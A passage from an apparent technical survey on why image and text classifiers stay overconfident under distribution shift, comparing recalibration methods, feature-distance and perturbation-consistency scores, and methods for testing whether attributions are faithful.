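From seen to unseen subtypes, accuracy fell by 29 to 40 points on CIFAR-100, ImageNet-25 and the two BREEDS tasks, and by 7 to 13 on iNaturalist, where the classes are biological orders and the subtypes are species. Confidence fell by only 2 to 16 points. On ImageNet-25, for example, the ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 91.0% to 60.7%, while its mean confidence fell from 93.4% to 82.3%. Its ECE rose from 2.5 to 21.7 points. Across all networks, ECE was 2 to 22 points on seen subtypes and 9 to 46 on unseen ones.

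The AUROC fell by 0.15 to 0.18 on most benchmarks and by 0.05 on iNaturalist. These losses are serious, but the AUROC on unseen subtypes was still between 0.73 and 0.85, so the score was still of some use for choosing which predictions to review. In this respect the networks are more like hospital A than hospital B.

Su and colleagues also report the area under the risk–coverage curve, which is the average error rate among accepted predictions as the user accepts more of them, starting with the most confident. The area rose from 0.011 to 0.196 on ImageNet-25. Some of that increase was unavoidable, because even a perfect ranking would give about 0.09 when 39% of predictions are wrong.

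Accuracy and calibration on unseen subtypes varied widely between classes. The ImageNet-25 network had trained on three subtypes of big cat, and its accuracy on big cats fell from 96.0% on seen subtypes to 5.3% on unseen ones, with an ECE of 81 points. It had trained on 117 breeds of dog, and on unseen breeds it was still 96.0% accurate, with an ECE of 2.2 points. Across the 25 classes, the network tended to be less overconfident on unseen subtypes of a class when it had trained on more subtypes of that class (rank correlation −0.82). To test whether the number of subtypes was the cause, Su and colleagues raised it from one to four while keeping the number of training images per class fixed. The gap in ECE between seen and unseen subtypes shrank from 31 points to 23.

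### Novelty compared with visible damage

Su and colleagues tested whether a network that loses accuracy always keeps too much confidence, whatever the reason for the loss. They applied 15 standard corruptions, such as noise and blur, to images of seen subtypes at five severities. For each corruption, they interpolated between severities to find where accuracy fell as much as it had on the unseen subtypes, and recorded the drop in confidence there. They then averaged the drops over all the corruptions that could reduce accuracy that much.

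At equal accuracy loss, corruption lowered confidence by 17.3 points on average and subtype shift lowered it by 9.9. The drop was larger for corruption on all four benchmarks, though on iNaturalist that result is based on only three corruptions, because most of the others reduced accuracy too much even at the lowest severity. These networks' confidence therefore responds more to visible degradation than to new subtypes in normal-looking images.

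A radiologist can see that a film is blurred, so a lower confidence score on it partly repeats what she already knows. When a film looks normal but shows a variant missing from the training data, she has less reason to be suspicious, and the score is a weaker warning.

The difference also limits how well average confidence can be used to estimate accuracy. In *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021) found that average confidence on new data overstates accuracy, but that the drop in average confidence from old data to new is a good guide to the drop in accuracy. They fitted this relation on artificially altered images and applied it to natural shifts such as sketches, where it cut the error in predicted accuracy by nearly half compared with other methods. But if someone fitted a proportional relation on corrupted images and applied it to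 unseen subtypes, where confidence fell by 9.9 points instead of 17.3, they would estimate less than 60% of the true loss of accuracy.

### Satellite images under cloud and noise

Visible damage to an image does not always lower confidence enough either. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 encoders, networks that turn a satellite or aerial image into a list of numbers. Eight had been trained on satellite or aerial images, seven had been trained on ordinary photographs, and one was a random baseline. The researchers left each encoder unchanged, trained a linear classifier on its output, and added synthetic cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images of four datasets.

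On clean images, the classifiers averaged 84% accuracy with an ECE of about 0.04. Accuracy fell to 34% at the third of five cloud levels and to 15% at the fifth, where ECE ranged from 0.32 to 0.82 depending on the encoder. Almost all the miscalibration was overconfidence.

Lehmann and colleagues then tested whether a user could avoid the errors by deferring the least confident 10% of predictions to a person. On clean images, this raised accuracy on the remaining predictions. As the damage increased, the gain shrank to zero, and for a few encoders deferral slightly lowered accuracy. They conclude that a user cannot avoid high-confidence errors by deferring the least confident predictions.

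Part of the shrinkage follows from the lower accuracy itself. Removing a tenth of the predictions can raise accuracy by at most 9 points when 84% are right, but by less than 2 when 15% are right. The excess area under the risk–coverage curve is more convincing evidence because it compares each ranking with the best possible one for the same number of errors. It was 0.038 on clean images and 0.187 at the third cloud level, so the order of the confidence scores had deteriorated badly as well as their values.

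### Text classifiers and language models

Most of the evidence comes from images, but similar failures occur with text. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) tested classifiers on sentences changed in ways that leave the meaning mostly intact. Writing everything in capitals reduced one classifier's accuracy from 68% to 50% and raised its ECE from 0.170 to 0.260. A fine-tuned model was much better calibrated on the original text, with an ECE of 0.056, but its ECE rose to 0.202 when the text was in capitals.

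The largest ECE comes from *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026), which describes a small classifier that predicts from a video-language model's internal activity whether the model has seen enough of a clip to answer a question. The classifier's ECE was between 0.10 and 0.14 on three evaluations similar to its training data and 0.81 on an external benchmark. Its accuracy on that benchmark was 14% with the old decision threshold and 87% with a threshold chosen for the new data. This improvement may mean little, because if the old threshold produced the same answer for every clip, always giving the opposite answer would have been right 86% of the time without any classifier.

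It is harder to say what counts as a shift for general language models, because outsiders rarely know what the training data contained. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered study in which current models' confidence exceeded their accuracy on average across a variety of tasks. The study did not compare familiar with shifted questions, so it cannot show that shift caused the overconfidence.

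Studies that do call their tests shifts often calibrate on data that differ from the test data. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the calibration and test questions come from different groups of languages. The models' own token probabilities, which need no calibration data, had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.14 in this test. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports that overconfidence was the main fault of Mistral-7B, an open language model, on out-of-distribution questions.

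On shifted inputs, one method can also rank failures better than another but be less well calibrated. *CALIBER* (2026) compares training methods on mathematics problems and then tests the models on science and general-knowledge questions. Some competing methods ranked failures slightly better than the paper's proposed method but had larger calibration errors.

### Underconfident models and the effect of pretraining

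Not every classifier is overconfident under shift. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three older image architectures with three newer ones that had been extensively pretrained (trained on a large general dataset before the task itself). On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the newer networks were underconfident. ConvNeXt was more accurate than an older Vision Transformer (86.2% against 81.8%) but worse calibrated (an ECE of 0.094 against 0.038).

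Under shift, the comparison reversed. On ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set for the same classes, ECE rose by 0.016 to 0.051 in the older networks and fell by 0.022 to 0.037 in the newer ones. Artificial corruptions had the same effect, and the newer networks' ECE fell as the corruptions became more severe, even though the networks made more mistakes.

This is because shift raised confidence relative to accuracy in both the older and newer networks, but the newer ones started out underconfident. If a network's confidence is 9 points too low, a shift that lowers its accuracy by 9 points more than its confidence would make it perfectly calibrated, and a stronger shift would make it overconfident. Hekler and colleagues also found that confidence rose less relative to accuracy in the newer networks, so their initial underconfidence does not explain the whole difference.

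Models that compare images with text descriptions, such as CLIP and SigLIP, are another exception. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) reports that the raw similarity scores of these two models produce nearly equal probabilities for all classes, so their confidence is far too low. Classifiers trained for the specific task tend to be overconfident on the same shifted data.

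Pretraining usually improves calibration under shift. Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models on eight tasks with natural shifts, and those that started from large pretrained models were consistently better calibrated than those that started from random weights. In a control experiment by Su and colleagues, using a network pretrained on ImageNet reduced the rise in ECE on unseen subtypes from 19.2 points to 12.8. Confidence fell by 14.5 points with pretraining and 11.2 points without it, for a similar loss of accuracy.

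The same control weakens the contrast between unseen subtypes and corruption. In the network trained from scratch, confidence fell 0.37 points for each point of accuracy lost on unseen subtypes and 0.76 points for each point lost to corruption. In the pretrained network, it fell 0.52 and 0.56 points. The gap narrowed partly because the pretrained network's confidence responded less to corruption. The finding that confidence responds mainly to visible degradation may therefore apply less to the pretrained models that many developers now use.

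In the satellite study, more relevant pretraining data did not guarantee better calibration. On clean images, encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images were as accurate and as well calibrated as those pretrained on photographs. At the third cloud level, their average ECE was 0.40, compared with 0.24 for the encoders pretrained on photographs. The two groups also differ in architecture, size and training method, and Lehmann and colleagues do not claim that the choice of images caused the gap.

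### Why networks stay confident

One proposed mechanism is purely mathematical. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network is linear within each of a finite number of regions of the input space. If we multiply an input by a growing factor $\alpha$, the path eventually enters a region that it never leaves, and from then on every logit has the form

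$$z_k = a_k\,\alpha + b_k$$

If one class has the largest slope $a_k$, its lead over the others grows in proportion to $\alpha$, and the softmax confidence approaches 1. For two classes with slopes of 2.0 and 1.5 and no constant terms, the confidence is 0.73 at $\alpha = 2$ and 0.993 at $\alpha = 10$. This happens whether or not there were any training data in that direction.

The argument explains high confidence on extreme inputs, such as a laboratory value entered in the wrong unit. It explains less about images, because pixel values are bounded and a film from another hospital is not an old film with its pixel values scaled up. It also does not predict the fall in confidence that Su and colleagues measured on corrupted images.

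Classifiers may be overconfident on unseen subtypes because they represent them too much like seen ones. Su and colleagues suggest that this happens when a network is trained only on broad labels and merges the subtypes of each class internally. Lehmann and colleagues propose something similar for satellite images. On a similarity scale where 1 means no change, the representations of clean and corrupted images had a similarity of about 0.82 in encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images and 0.61 in those pretrained on photographs. If corruption hardly changes the representation, the classifier built on it is likely to stay about as confident. The evidence is correlational, and one encoder, Panopticon, was the least overconfident despite a similarity of 0.79.

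Spurious features also affect confidence under shift, and the effect depends on how the shift changes the feature. Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, model a network that relies entirely on a spurious feature and consider shifts in which the feature is missing, is less predictive, or points to the wrong class. They use the model to study accuracy, but it also has implications for confidence.

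Suppose a network chooses between two equally common diagnoses using only the hospital tag. Its logits are 3 and 0 when the tag is clear (confidence 0.95) and 1 and 0 when it is faint (confidence 0.73). At the training hospital, both confidences match the true probabilities. At a new hospital, the true class probabilities are $\mathrm{softmax}(c\,z)$, where $z$ is the vector of logits and $c$ describes how much of the link between tag and diagnosis remains.

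| Link at the new hospital | $c$ | Right at 0.95 | Right at 0.73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1 | 95% | 73% |
| Weaker | 1/3 | 73% | 58% |
| Gone | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Reversed | −1/3 | 27% | 42% |

The row with no link between tag and diagnosis adds a case that is not in the paper, a hospital that prints the tag on films regardless of diagnosis. The tag still appears, so the scores stay at 0.95 and 0.73, but they no longer indicate which predictions are right. If the link reverses, the more confident predictions are less accurate. A weaker link keeps the predictions in the right order of confidence, so lowering the scores would be enough to correct them.

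If the tag is absent, both logits are zero, so every film gets a score of 0.50 and half the predictions are right. The network is then inaccurate but perfectly calibrated. A spurious feature causes overconfidence only if it is still present after its link with the label has weakened or broken.

Real networks seldom depend on a single feature. Kumar and colleagues illustrate a missing feature with the Living-17 benchmark, where a network might learn to recognise bears by the sloth bear's shaggy mane and then be tested on polar bears, which lack it. If every class depended on such features, confidence on unseen subtypes would fall to about 6%, the chance level for 17 classes. The ResNet-50 tested by Su and colleagues had 84% confidence and 57% accuracy on the benchmark's unseen subtypes, so other features must have kept its confidence high.

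### Benchmark shifts and deployment

Artificial corruptions allow controlled comparisons because the original and damaged images differ only in the corruption, but they may not be representative of natural shifts. Guillory and colleagues found that several common measures of the distance between datasets could predict accuracy on held-out artificial shifts but not on natural ones. Natural benchmarks are more realistic, but their images often differ in several ways at once, so it is harder to tell which change made the confidence score less reliable.

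Some benchmarks are also hard by design. ImageNet-A consists of natural photographs that its makers collected because classifiers get them wrong, so calibration error on it reflects near-worst cases. In the models Guillory and colleagues examined, accuracy was on average 87 points lower on ImageNet-A than on ordinary ImageNet images, compared with 23 points lower on their other natural shifts.

Calibration results from one domain may not hold in another. On four biomedical datasets, Hekler and colleagues found that convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers in both the older and newer generations, so the pattern from ImageNet would not have helped in choosing a model. Good calibration on unshifted data is also a poor predictor of calibration under shift. When Lehmann and colleagues ranked their 16 encoders by ECE on clean images and again at the third cloud level, the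 two rankings had a correlation of only 0.07.

Benchmarks usually test a shifted population on its own, whereas a hospital may receive a few unfamiliar films among many familiar ones. If 10% of the inputs to the ResNet-50 on ImageNet-25 were unseen subtypes, its overall accuracy would be 88.0% and its mean confidence 92.3%. That gap of about 4 points might not cause concern, but the unseen subtypes would account for a third of the model's errors.

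A hospital cannot learn from a benchmark how often such inputs will arrive, or whether a spurious feature will persist there. The natural shifts that Kumar and colleagues studied behaved mostly as if predictive features were missing or weaker. They found the effects of reversal in datasets that researchers had built to produce it. The confidence measurements described here do not record which features each network used for each image. They show that wrong predictions often receive high scores, as right ones do, but not whether an attribution could have separated them.

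## Experiments on repairing confidence under shift

Explanations are less useful if an engineer can correct the confidence score itself. With enough labelled films from the new hospital, she can recalibrate directly, as in the examples of hospitals A and B. Often, though, she has only unlabelled films, or none because the network has not yet been deployed there. Several repair methods exist for these situations, and they are the main alternatives to explanations.

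### How the repair methods work

The developer chooses the constant $T$ for temperature scaling using labelled held-out data, usually from the original hospital. She picks the value that minimizes the average negative logarithm of the scaled probability of the correct class. For logits of 4, 1 and 0, raising $T$ from 1 to 2 lowers confidence from 0.94 to 0.74. Vector scaling is more flexible because it uses a separate multiplier and offset for each class. Both methods correct only the overconfidence present in the held-out data, and the network may be more overconfident at the next hospital.

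A variant of temperature scaling adds images unrelated to the task, such as close-up photographs of textures, to the calibration data. No class is right for these images, so the developer labels each one with equal probabilities for all classes and fits the temperature $T$ on the mixture. Suppose a two-class network gives a confidence of 0.95 to each of 100 calibration films and is right on 95 of them. On the films alone, the best temperature is 1. If the network also gives 0.95 to each of ten texture photographs, the best single confidence for all 110 images is $(95 + 5)/110 = 0.91$, which corresponds to $T = 1.28$. Confidence is then 4 points too low at the original hospital, but at a new hospital where the network is right 80% of the time, it is 11 points too high instead of 15.

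Two other methods choose a temperature for each input. Energy-based calibration computes the energy of the logits, $-\log \sum_k \exp(z_k)$, and raises the temperature for inputs whose energy is more typical of wrong predictions and unrelated images than of right predictions. Density-aware calibration adjusts the temperature using the distances between the network's internal representations of an input and their nearest neighbours in the training data.

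Importance weighting is meant for covariate shift. The engineer estimates the ratio of how common each kind of film is at the new hospital to how common it is in the calibration set, for example by training a second classifier to tell the two hospitals' films apart. She then recalibrates with each film weighted by its ratio. In the earlier scanner example, the new scanner's share of the films scored 0.75 rose from 50% to 80%. The weights are $0.2/0.5 = 0.4$ for the old scanner (90% right) and $0.8/0.5 = 1.6$ for the new one (60% right). The weighted accuracy is $(0.4 \times 0.9 + 1.6 \times 0.6)/2 = 0.66$, which matches the true accuracy on these films at the new hospital. She needs no labels from the new hospital, but this works only because the calibration set already contains films from the new scanner.

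Prior correction is for label shift. It adjusts each logit by the change in how common its class is:

$$z'_k = z_k + \log \pi_{\text{new}}(k) - \log \pi_{\text{old}}(k)$$

For the image with a pneumonia probability of 0.80 at Mount Sinai, correcting for the NIH's class frequencies lowers the pneumonia logit by 3.35 and raises the no-pneumonia logit by 0.41. The probability of pneumonia falls to about 0.09, so the predicted class changes. An engineer who doesn't know the new class frequencies can estimate them from unlabelled films. She starts with the old frequencies, corrects the probabilities, averages them over the new films to get revised frequencies, and repeats until the estimates stop changing.

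Ensembling averages the probabilities from several networks. If three networks give the same class probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the ensemble gives it 0.7. Confidence therefore falls when the networks disagree, and they may disagree more often on unfamiliar inputs.

| Method | Data needed from the new setting | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Direct recalibration | Labelled inputs | The labelled inputs are representative |
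| Temperature or vector scaling | None | Miscalibration stays the same |
| Scaling with unrelated images | None | The shift makes the network more overconfident |
| Energy-based calibration | None beyond the input itself | The logits of unreliable inputs have unusual energies |
| Density-aware calibration | None beyond the input itself | Unreliable inputs lie far from the training data |
| Importance weighting | Unlabelled inputs | Covariate shift, with similar inputs in the calibration set |
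| Prior correction | Class frequencies, or unlabelled inputs | Only the class frequencies change |
| Ensembling | None | The networks make different mistakes |

### A comparison on eight tasks

Roschewitz and colleagues compared calibration methods on eight image tasks, without giving the methods any data from the shifted test sets. In two tasks, the test images showed new subtypes of familiar classes. The other six tasks tested wildlife cameras in new places, drawings and paintings instead of photographs, mammograms from other scanners, tissue slides with different staining, and chest X-rays and retinal photographs from new sources. For each task, they trained six architectures from random weights and fine-tuned four or five foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on broad data. They did this with each of five training losses, producing 420 models.

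For single models, the methods that used unrelated images gave the best calibration under shift on all eight tasks. These images were always texture photographs, which look nothing like mammograms or tissue slides. Using about one texture photograph for every ten calibration images gave a good balance for most methods and tasks.

Temperature scaling with texture photographs was the most consistent method, and did at least as well as energy-based calibration, which was designed for shifted data. Adding the photographs had a statistically significant effect, but the calibration methods did not differ significantly once that effect was taken into account. The advantage of energy-based calibration in earlier comparisons may therefore have come from its extra images. Density-aware calibration helped substantially on mammograms, made calibration worse on tissue slides when combined with some other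 methods, and had little effect on chest X-rays or either subtype task.

Developers can also discourage overconfidence during training. Label smoothing replaces a target of 1 for the correct class with a slightly lower number, and entropy regularisation penalises near-certain outputs. Without recalibration, models trained with both had the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks. On the two subtype tasks, their ECE was half that of models with ordinary training. After recalibration, no training loss consistently beat the ordinary one.

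Methods that improved calibration under shift often worsened it on unshifted data. Roschewitz and colleagues saw this trade-off on five of the eight tasks, most clearly for the methods that used texture photographs. It arises in the invented example above because a single temperature lowers confidence on familiar and unfamiliar films alike. A developer who lowers confidence this way is assuming that shifted inputs will arrive and that the network will be overconfident on them. This would worsen calibration on a network like the newer ones that Hekler and colleagues tested, which were underconfident on ordinary photographs.

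Foundation models kept their advantage under shift even when the models trained from scratch received energy-based calibration. A further test indicated that this advantage came from pretraining, not model size. Energy-based calibration or temperature scaling with texture photographs still significantly improved on the foundation models' raw scores.

Ensembles of three models were better calibrated under shift than their members, whichever calibration method they used. Temperature scaling each model before averaging gave lower calibration error on shifted data than scaling the average, but on unshifted data, scaling the average was better for five tasks. Texture photographs often made ensembles worse, even under shift, probably because averaging already lowers confidence and the photographs then lower it too far. The best results came from fine-tuning foundation models, applying ordinary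 temperature scaling to each, and averaging them.

Kalita and Singh used retinal scans to test prior correction, which this comparison did not include. Only 8% of their training images showed drusen, a type of deposit under the retina, while the four classes were equally common in the test set. Before correction, their models recognised 14% of the drusen images on average. Correcting with the true test frequencies raised this average to 53%.

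They tracked the difference between accuracy and a score for how stable predictions are under slight changes to the image, but did not measure the effect on ECE. The difference shrank from 0.26 to 0.16 with the true class frequencies, but only to 0.22 with frequencies estimated from unlabelled scans. Label shift therefore explained part of the models' stable errors, and much of the benefit depended on knowing the new frequencies.

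### Recalibration on unseen subtypes

Su and colleagues fitted temperature and vector scaling on held-out images of seen subtypes, then applied them to unseen subtypes to measure how much overconfidence remained. The table gives the ResNet-50's ECE in percentage points, first for seen subtypes and then for unseen ones.

| Benchmark | Uncalibrated | Temperature scaling | Vector scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
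| ImageNet-25 | 2.5 / 21.7 | 1.4 / 17.8 | 1.0 / 16.6 |
| BREEDS Living-17 | 4.5 / 27.6 | 2.2 / 19.6 | 3.7 / 25.3 |
| BREEDS Nonliving-26 | 4.4 / 26.5 | 1.6 / 18.7 | 3.4 / 25.0 |
| iNaturalist | 10.3 / 19.3 | 1.4 / 8.3 | 4.8 / 12.5 |

Temperature scaling cut the calibration error (ECE) on unseen subtypes by 18% to 57%, but by more than half only on iNaturalist. Even there, the ECE on unseen subtypes was six times that on seen ones. Vector scaling did worse than temperature scaling on three of the four benchmarks, perhaps because its extra parameters fitted peculiarities of the seen subtypes. The pattern was similar for the other architectures. Across 20 combinations of architecture and benchmark, temperature scaling always narrowed the gap in ECE between seen and unseen subtypes, but a gap of 3 to 19 points remained.

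A higher temperature could have removed most of the calibration error on unseen subtypes. When Su and colleagues fitted the temperature on labelled images of those subtypes, it rose from 1.2–1.7 to 2–3, and their ECE fell to 2–5 points. The same temperature raised ECE on seen subtypes to about 10 points, so a system that receives both kinds of input would have to apply it only to the unseen subtypes.

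Importance weighting is unlikely to help with an unseen subtype. It gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new inputs, but the calibration data contain hardly any such examples.

To apply the higher temperature selectively, a system has to recognise unseen subtypes. Su and colleagues tried three standard OOD detection scores on this task: low confidence, energy and Mahalanobis distance. They measured how often each score ranked an unseen subtype as more novel than a seen one, so 0.5 is again chance. Mahalanobis distance is the distance from the network's internal representation of an input to the centre of the nearest class, allowing for the spread of the training data in each direction.

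Confidence and energy scored about 0.70 to 0.74 on ImageNet-25 and the two BREEDS tasks, but only 0.56 on iNaturalist. The Mahalanobis distance scored 0.45 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, perhaps because the network merges the subtypes of each class internally. With a network pretrained on ImageNet, the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.75 on ImageNet-25.

An AUROC of 0.70 is of little practical use for detecting unseen subtypes. A confidence threshold that flagged 5% of inputs from seen subtypes flagged 12% to 16% of inputs from unseen subtypes, and 6% on iNaturalist. If 100 of 1,000 inputs came from unseen subtypes, a detector with the 12% to 16% rate would flag 12 to 16 of them and miss at least 84, while also flagging 45 inputs from seen subtypes.

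Counting the subtypes in each class's training data gave a somewhat better warning. On ImageNet-25, average overconfidence on unseen subtypes was 21.6 points across all classes and 10.2 points in the half of the classes with the most subtypes. A developer can calculate the count before deployment, but it did not identify which individual classes would fail.

### What rescaling leaves unchanged

Even a perfect temperature would barely change the ranking of predictions. Temperature scaling can reorder a few inputs when there are three or more classes, but this has little effect in practice on AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. In 48 runs by Kalita and Singh, the average AUROC was 0.876 both before and after temperature scaling. On ImageNet-25, a temperature fitted on the unseen subtypes would therefore make their average confidence nearly match their accuracy but leave the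 AUROC for detecting failures at about 0.78.

Ensembles, prior correction and input-specific temperatures can change how predictions rank by confidence, because they use information beyond the original confidence score. But Roschewitz and colleagues judged ensembles and input-specific temperatures by calibration measures, so their results do not show how much either improved the ranking.

### Adding a distance in feature space

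That extra information might be found in the feature vector, the list of several hundred or more numbers from which a network's last layer computes the logits. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, point out that confidence reduces this vector to a single number. In a vision transformer with 768 features, small changes to the vector along 767 independent directions can leave confidence almost the same. Two inputs can therefore have the same confidence but quite different features.

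Their method, CANARY, combines confidence with a distance between feature vectors:

1. Collect the feature vectors of all training images that the network classifies correctly. Find the 512 directions in which they vary most, and remove these from every vector.
2. For a new image, take what remains of its feature vector and measure the distance to the 100th nearest training image of the predicted class.
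3. Convert the distance and the confidence into percentiles among correctly classified validation images, so that a high percentile means a typical distance or a high confidence.
4. Add the logarithms of the two percentiles, with a weight on each chosen to give the best failure ranking on unshifted validation data.

None of the steps requires further training or data from the new setting. The calculation adds about 50 microseconds per image on a desktop graphics card.

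Most existing feature distances ranked failures worse than confidence did. On shifted images, the Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.81 with one network and 0.42, worse than chance, with another. Shin and Kim argue that most such distances are also redundant when combined with confidence. Training pushes the classes apart in feature space, and the last layer computes its logits from that separation. A distance that mainly reflects how clearly an input belongs to one class therefore repeats information already in the confidence score.

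The experiments varied one design choice at a time. Measuring distance to the predicted class instead of to the whole training set raised AUROC by 5.6 percentage points when distance was used alone, but by only about 0.2 points when it was combined with confidence.

CANARY's first step is meant to remove the redundant part, on the assumption that the directions with the most variation are the ones that separate the classes. The paper's own checks suggest that this step matters little. On Swin-B, a network for which CANARY's gains were relatively large, removing anywhere from 0 to 512 directions changed the combined AUROC by less than 0.001. The comparison with the predicted class seems more important under natural shift. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong, this comparison improved the ranking for every network, whereas distance to the whole training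 set made the ranking worse for one.

Shin and Kim tested five networks on 77 shifted datasets: 75 combinations of image corruption type and severity, ImageNet-A, and ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects. CANARY did at least as well as confidence in 382 of the 385 network–dataset pairs when measured by excess area under the risk–coverage curve, and in 379 when measured by AUROC, where its largest loss was 0.0002.

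The gains were also small. Average AUROC over the 77 datasets rose from 0.8537 to 0.8545 for the vision transformer ViT-B/16, from 0.8531 to 0.8576 for ConvNeXt-B, and from 0.8318 to 0.8406 for EfficientNet-B4. For EfficientNet-B4, this means that about nine more of every 1,000 pairs of one right and one wrong prediction are in the correct order. For ViT-B/16, the gain is less than one pair per 1,000. Some gains were larger on natural shifts, such as a rise from 0.820 to 0.839 for Swin-B on ImageNet-R. On ImageNet-A, ResNet-50 rose only from 0.554 to 0.556, so its ranking was still close to chance.

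CANARY rarely does harm, partly because it gives confidence between 70% and 95% of the weight and so seldom departs far from it. The gains tended to be larger for networks whose confidence ranked failures less well on ordinary images. Two versions of ViT-B/16 that differed only in their fine-tuning followed this pattern. The one with the weaker initial ranking gained 0.42 percentage points, and the other gained 0.08.

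Some competing scores did better on particular shifts. One based on distance to the boundary between classes reached an AUROC of 0.856 for ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-R, compared with 0.829 for CANARY and 0.827 for confidence. In other settings, the same score fell as much as 0.066 below confidence, so a user who doesn't know which shift to expect can't tell whether it will help.

Shin and Kim acknowledge that CANARY cannot detect an error if the image's features are typical of the wrong class. This could easily happen with the hospital tag. If the knee network relies heavily on the tag, a healthy knee with a tag may have nearly the same features as the tagged arthritic knees in the training data, in which case confidence would be high and the distance small.

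### Testing whether predictions survive small changes

Perturbation consistency gets extra information by altering the input. Kalita and Singh computed a score from six mild changes by averaging two quantities: the fraction of changes that leave the predicted label the same, and one minus the average change in confidence. The flip inequality implies that this score can add information beyond the logits only if right and wrong predictions with the same logits respond differently to the changes.

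On unaltered images, consistency mostly failed to reveal errors that confidence missed. Across 16 combinations of a convolutional network and a dataset, consistency ranked failures with an average AUROC of 0.819, compared with 0.876 for confidence, a difference of 0.057 (95% confidence interval 0.043 to 0.073). Consistency also took 8 to 15 times as long to compute. Among predictions with a confidence of at least 0.90, the fraction of unchanged labels identified failures no better than chance (AUROC 0.508). Among predictions with similar logit margins, the size of the logit displacement barely separated correct predictions from incorrect ones (AUROC 0.515).

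Averaging confidence over flipped or slightly moved copies of each image gave an AUROC of 0.939 on 14 networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, compared with 0.920 for ordinary confidence and 0.904 for consistency. Averaging can make the estimated probabilities more accurate, while consistency, which counts disagreements between the copies, mostly repeats information about the margin.

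Over all 19 corruptions of the CIFAR-10 images, consistency was still slightly behind confidence, at 0.828 against 0.835. On the four types of noise, however, consistency ranked failures better than the logit margin by 0.05 to 0.11. A score from the blur alone reached 0.878 on the noisy images, compared with 0.753 for the margin. Blurring removes some of the noise, so if a prediction changes after blurring, the noise probably caused the original prediction.

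Across the 19 corruptions, a combined score tended to gain more from the consistency features when average confidence exceeded accuracy by a wider margin (rank correlation 0.88). The gain was 0.13 for noise, but Kalita and Singh had fitted the combined score on labelled images with the same corruption. The table shows how much of the gain remained when they fitted it on other data.

| Labelled data used to fit the combined score | Corruption in the test | Change in AUROC from adding consistency |
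|---|---|---|
| Same type of noise | Noise | +0.13 |
| Other corruptions, including other types of noise | Noise | +0.067 |
| Unaltered images only | Noise | +0.009 |
| Corruptions other than noise | Noise | +0.002 |
| Corruptions other than blur | Blur | −0.046 |

The gain nearly disappeared when the training data contained no noise, and the added features made the ranking worse on blur. An engineer with labelled examples of a shift could use consistency to improve the ranking, but she could also use those labels to recalibrate directly. Without labels, she has no good reason to expect consistency to improve the ranking.

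Deliberate attacks are the other case in which consistency helped. Kalita and Singh used a standard attack that repeatedly adjusts an image's pixels to push the network away from the right answer. When each pixel could change by at most 2 out of 255 brightness levels, the network tended to be more confident on attacked images than on unaltered ones. Confidence therefore separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.37, compared with 0.83 for consistency. On a mixture of attacked and unaltered images, consistency also ranked failures better, scoring 0.87 against 0.32 for confidence.

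An attacker who knows about the consistency check can evade it by also making the wrong prediction stable under the six changes. At a limit of 4 brightness levels, this attack reduced the detection AUROC to 0.09 but succeeded on only 6% of images, compared with 98% for the ordinary attack. Kalita and Singh tried only one attack of this kind and do not claim that the check makes a network secure.

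### The baseline for explanations

These experiments show that explanations should be compared against a stronger baseline than the raw confidence score. Let $C'$ be the repaired confidence and $S$ the other signals that take no more computation than the explanation, such as a feature distance or an average over altered copies of the input. The value of an explanation $Z$ is then $R_{C' \cup S \cup Z} - R_{C' \cup S}$. The same baseline applies to detectors built on attributions.

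The choice of baseline can account for most of an explanation's apparent benefit. In the worked example with 100 predictions at 0.9, a user who trusted the raw score lost 0.20 per case. Recalibration brought her payoff to 0, and a noisy attribution then raised it to 0.048. A study that compared the attribution with the raw score would report a gain of 0.248 per case, but 0.20 of that would come from recalibration alone. If a feature distance flagged the same 52 films as the noisy attribution, the attribution would add nothing to it.

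The comparison also has to give both sides the same data. The user of the attribution needed to know how often the network was right when it relied on the tag, which usually requires labelled films from the new hospital. An engineer with the same labels could recalibrate the network, or fit a combination of confidence and consistency to the actual shift. If neither has labels, the attribution should be compared with methods that need none, such as an ensemble of temperature-scaled models.

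The tag remains a hard case for these alternatives, because a new temperature, a feature distance and a slight blur can all fail to reveal that the network relies on it. An attribution could still distinguish the films on which the network relies on the tag from those on which it relies on the joint, if the attribution is faithful on films from the new hospital.

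## Tests of attribution faithfulness and stability on shifted inputs

Researchers usually test whether an attribution is faithful by deleting parts of the input and recording how the prediction changes. If the attribution is faithful, deleting the features it ranks highest should change the prediction a lot, and deleting everything else should change it little. The test tracks the probability of the predicted class, whether or not that class is right, so an engineer can run it on unlabelled inputs.

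### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Let $\hat y$ be the class a model predicts for a text $x$, and let $R$ be the words that an attribution ranks highest. For an altered text $x'$, the drop in the probability of the predicted class is

$$d(x') = \max\bigl(0,\; p(\hat y \mid x) - p(\hat y \mid x')\bigr)$$

Comprehensiveness is high if deleting $R$ causes a large drop. Sufficiency is high if keeping only $R$ causes a small one. The normalised versions divide by the drop for a blank text $x_0$:

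$$\text{comprehensiveness} = \frac{d(x \setminus R)}{d(x_0)} \qquad \text{sufficiency} = 1 - \frac{d(R)}{d(x_0)}$$

Some papers skip the normalisation and define sufficiency as the plain drop, in which case lower is better.

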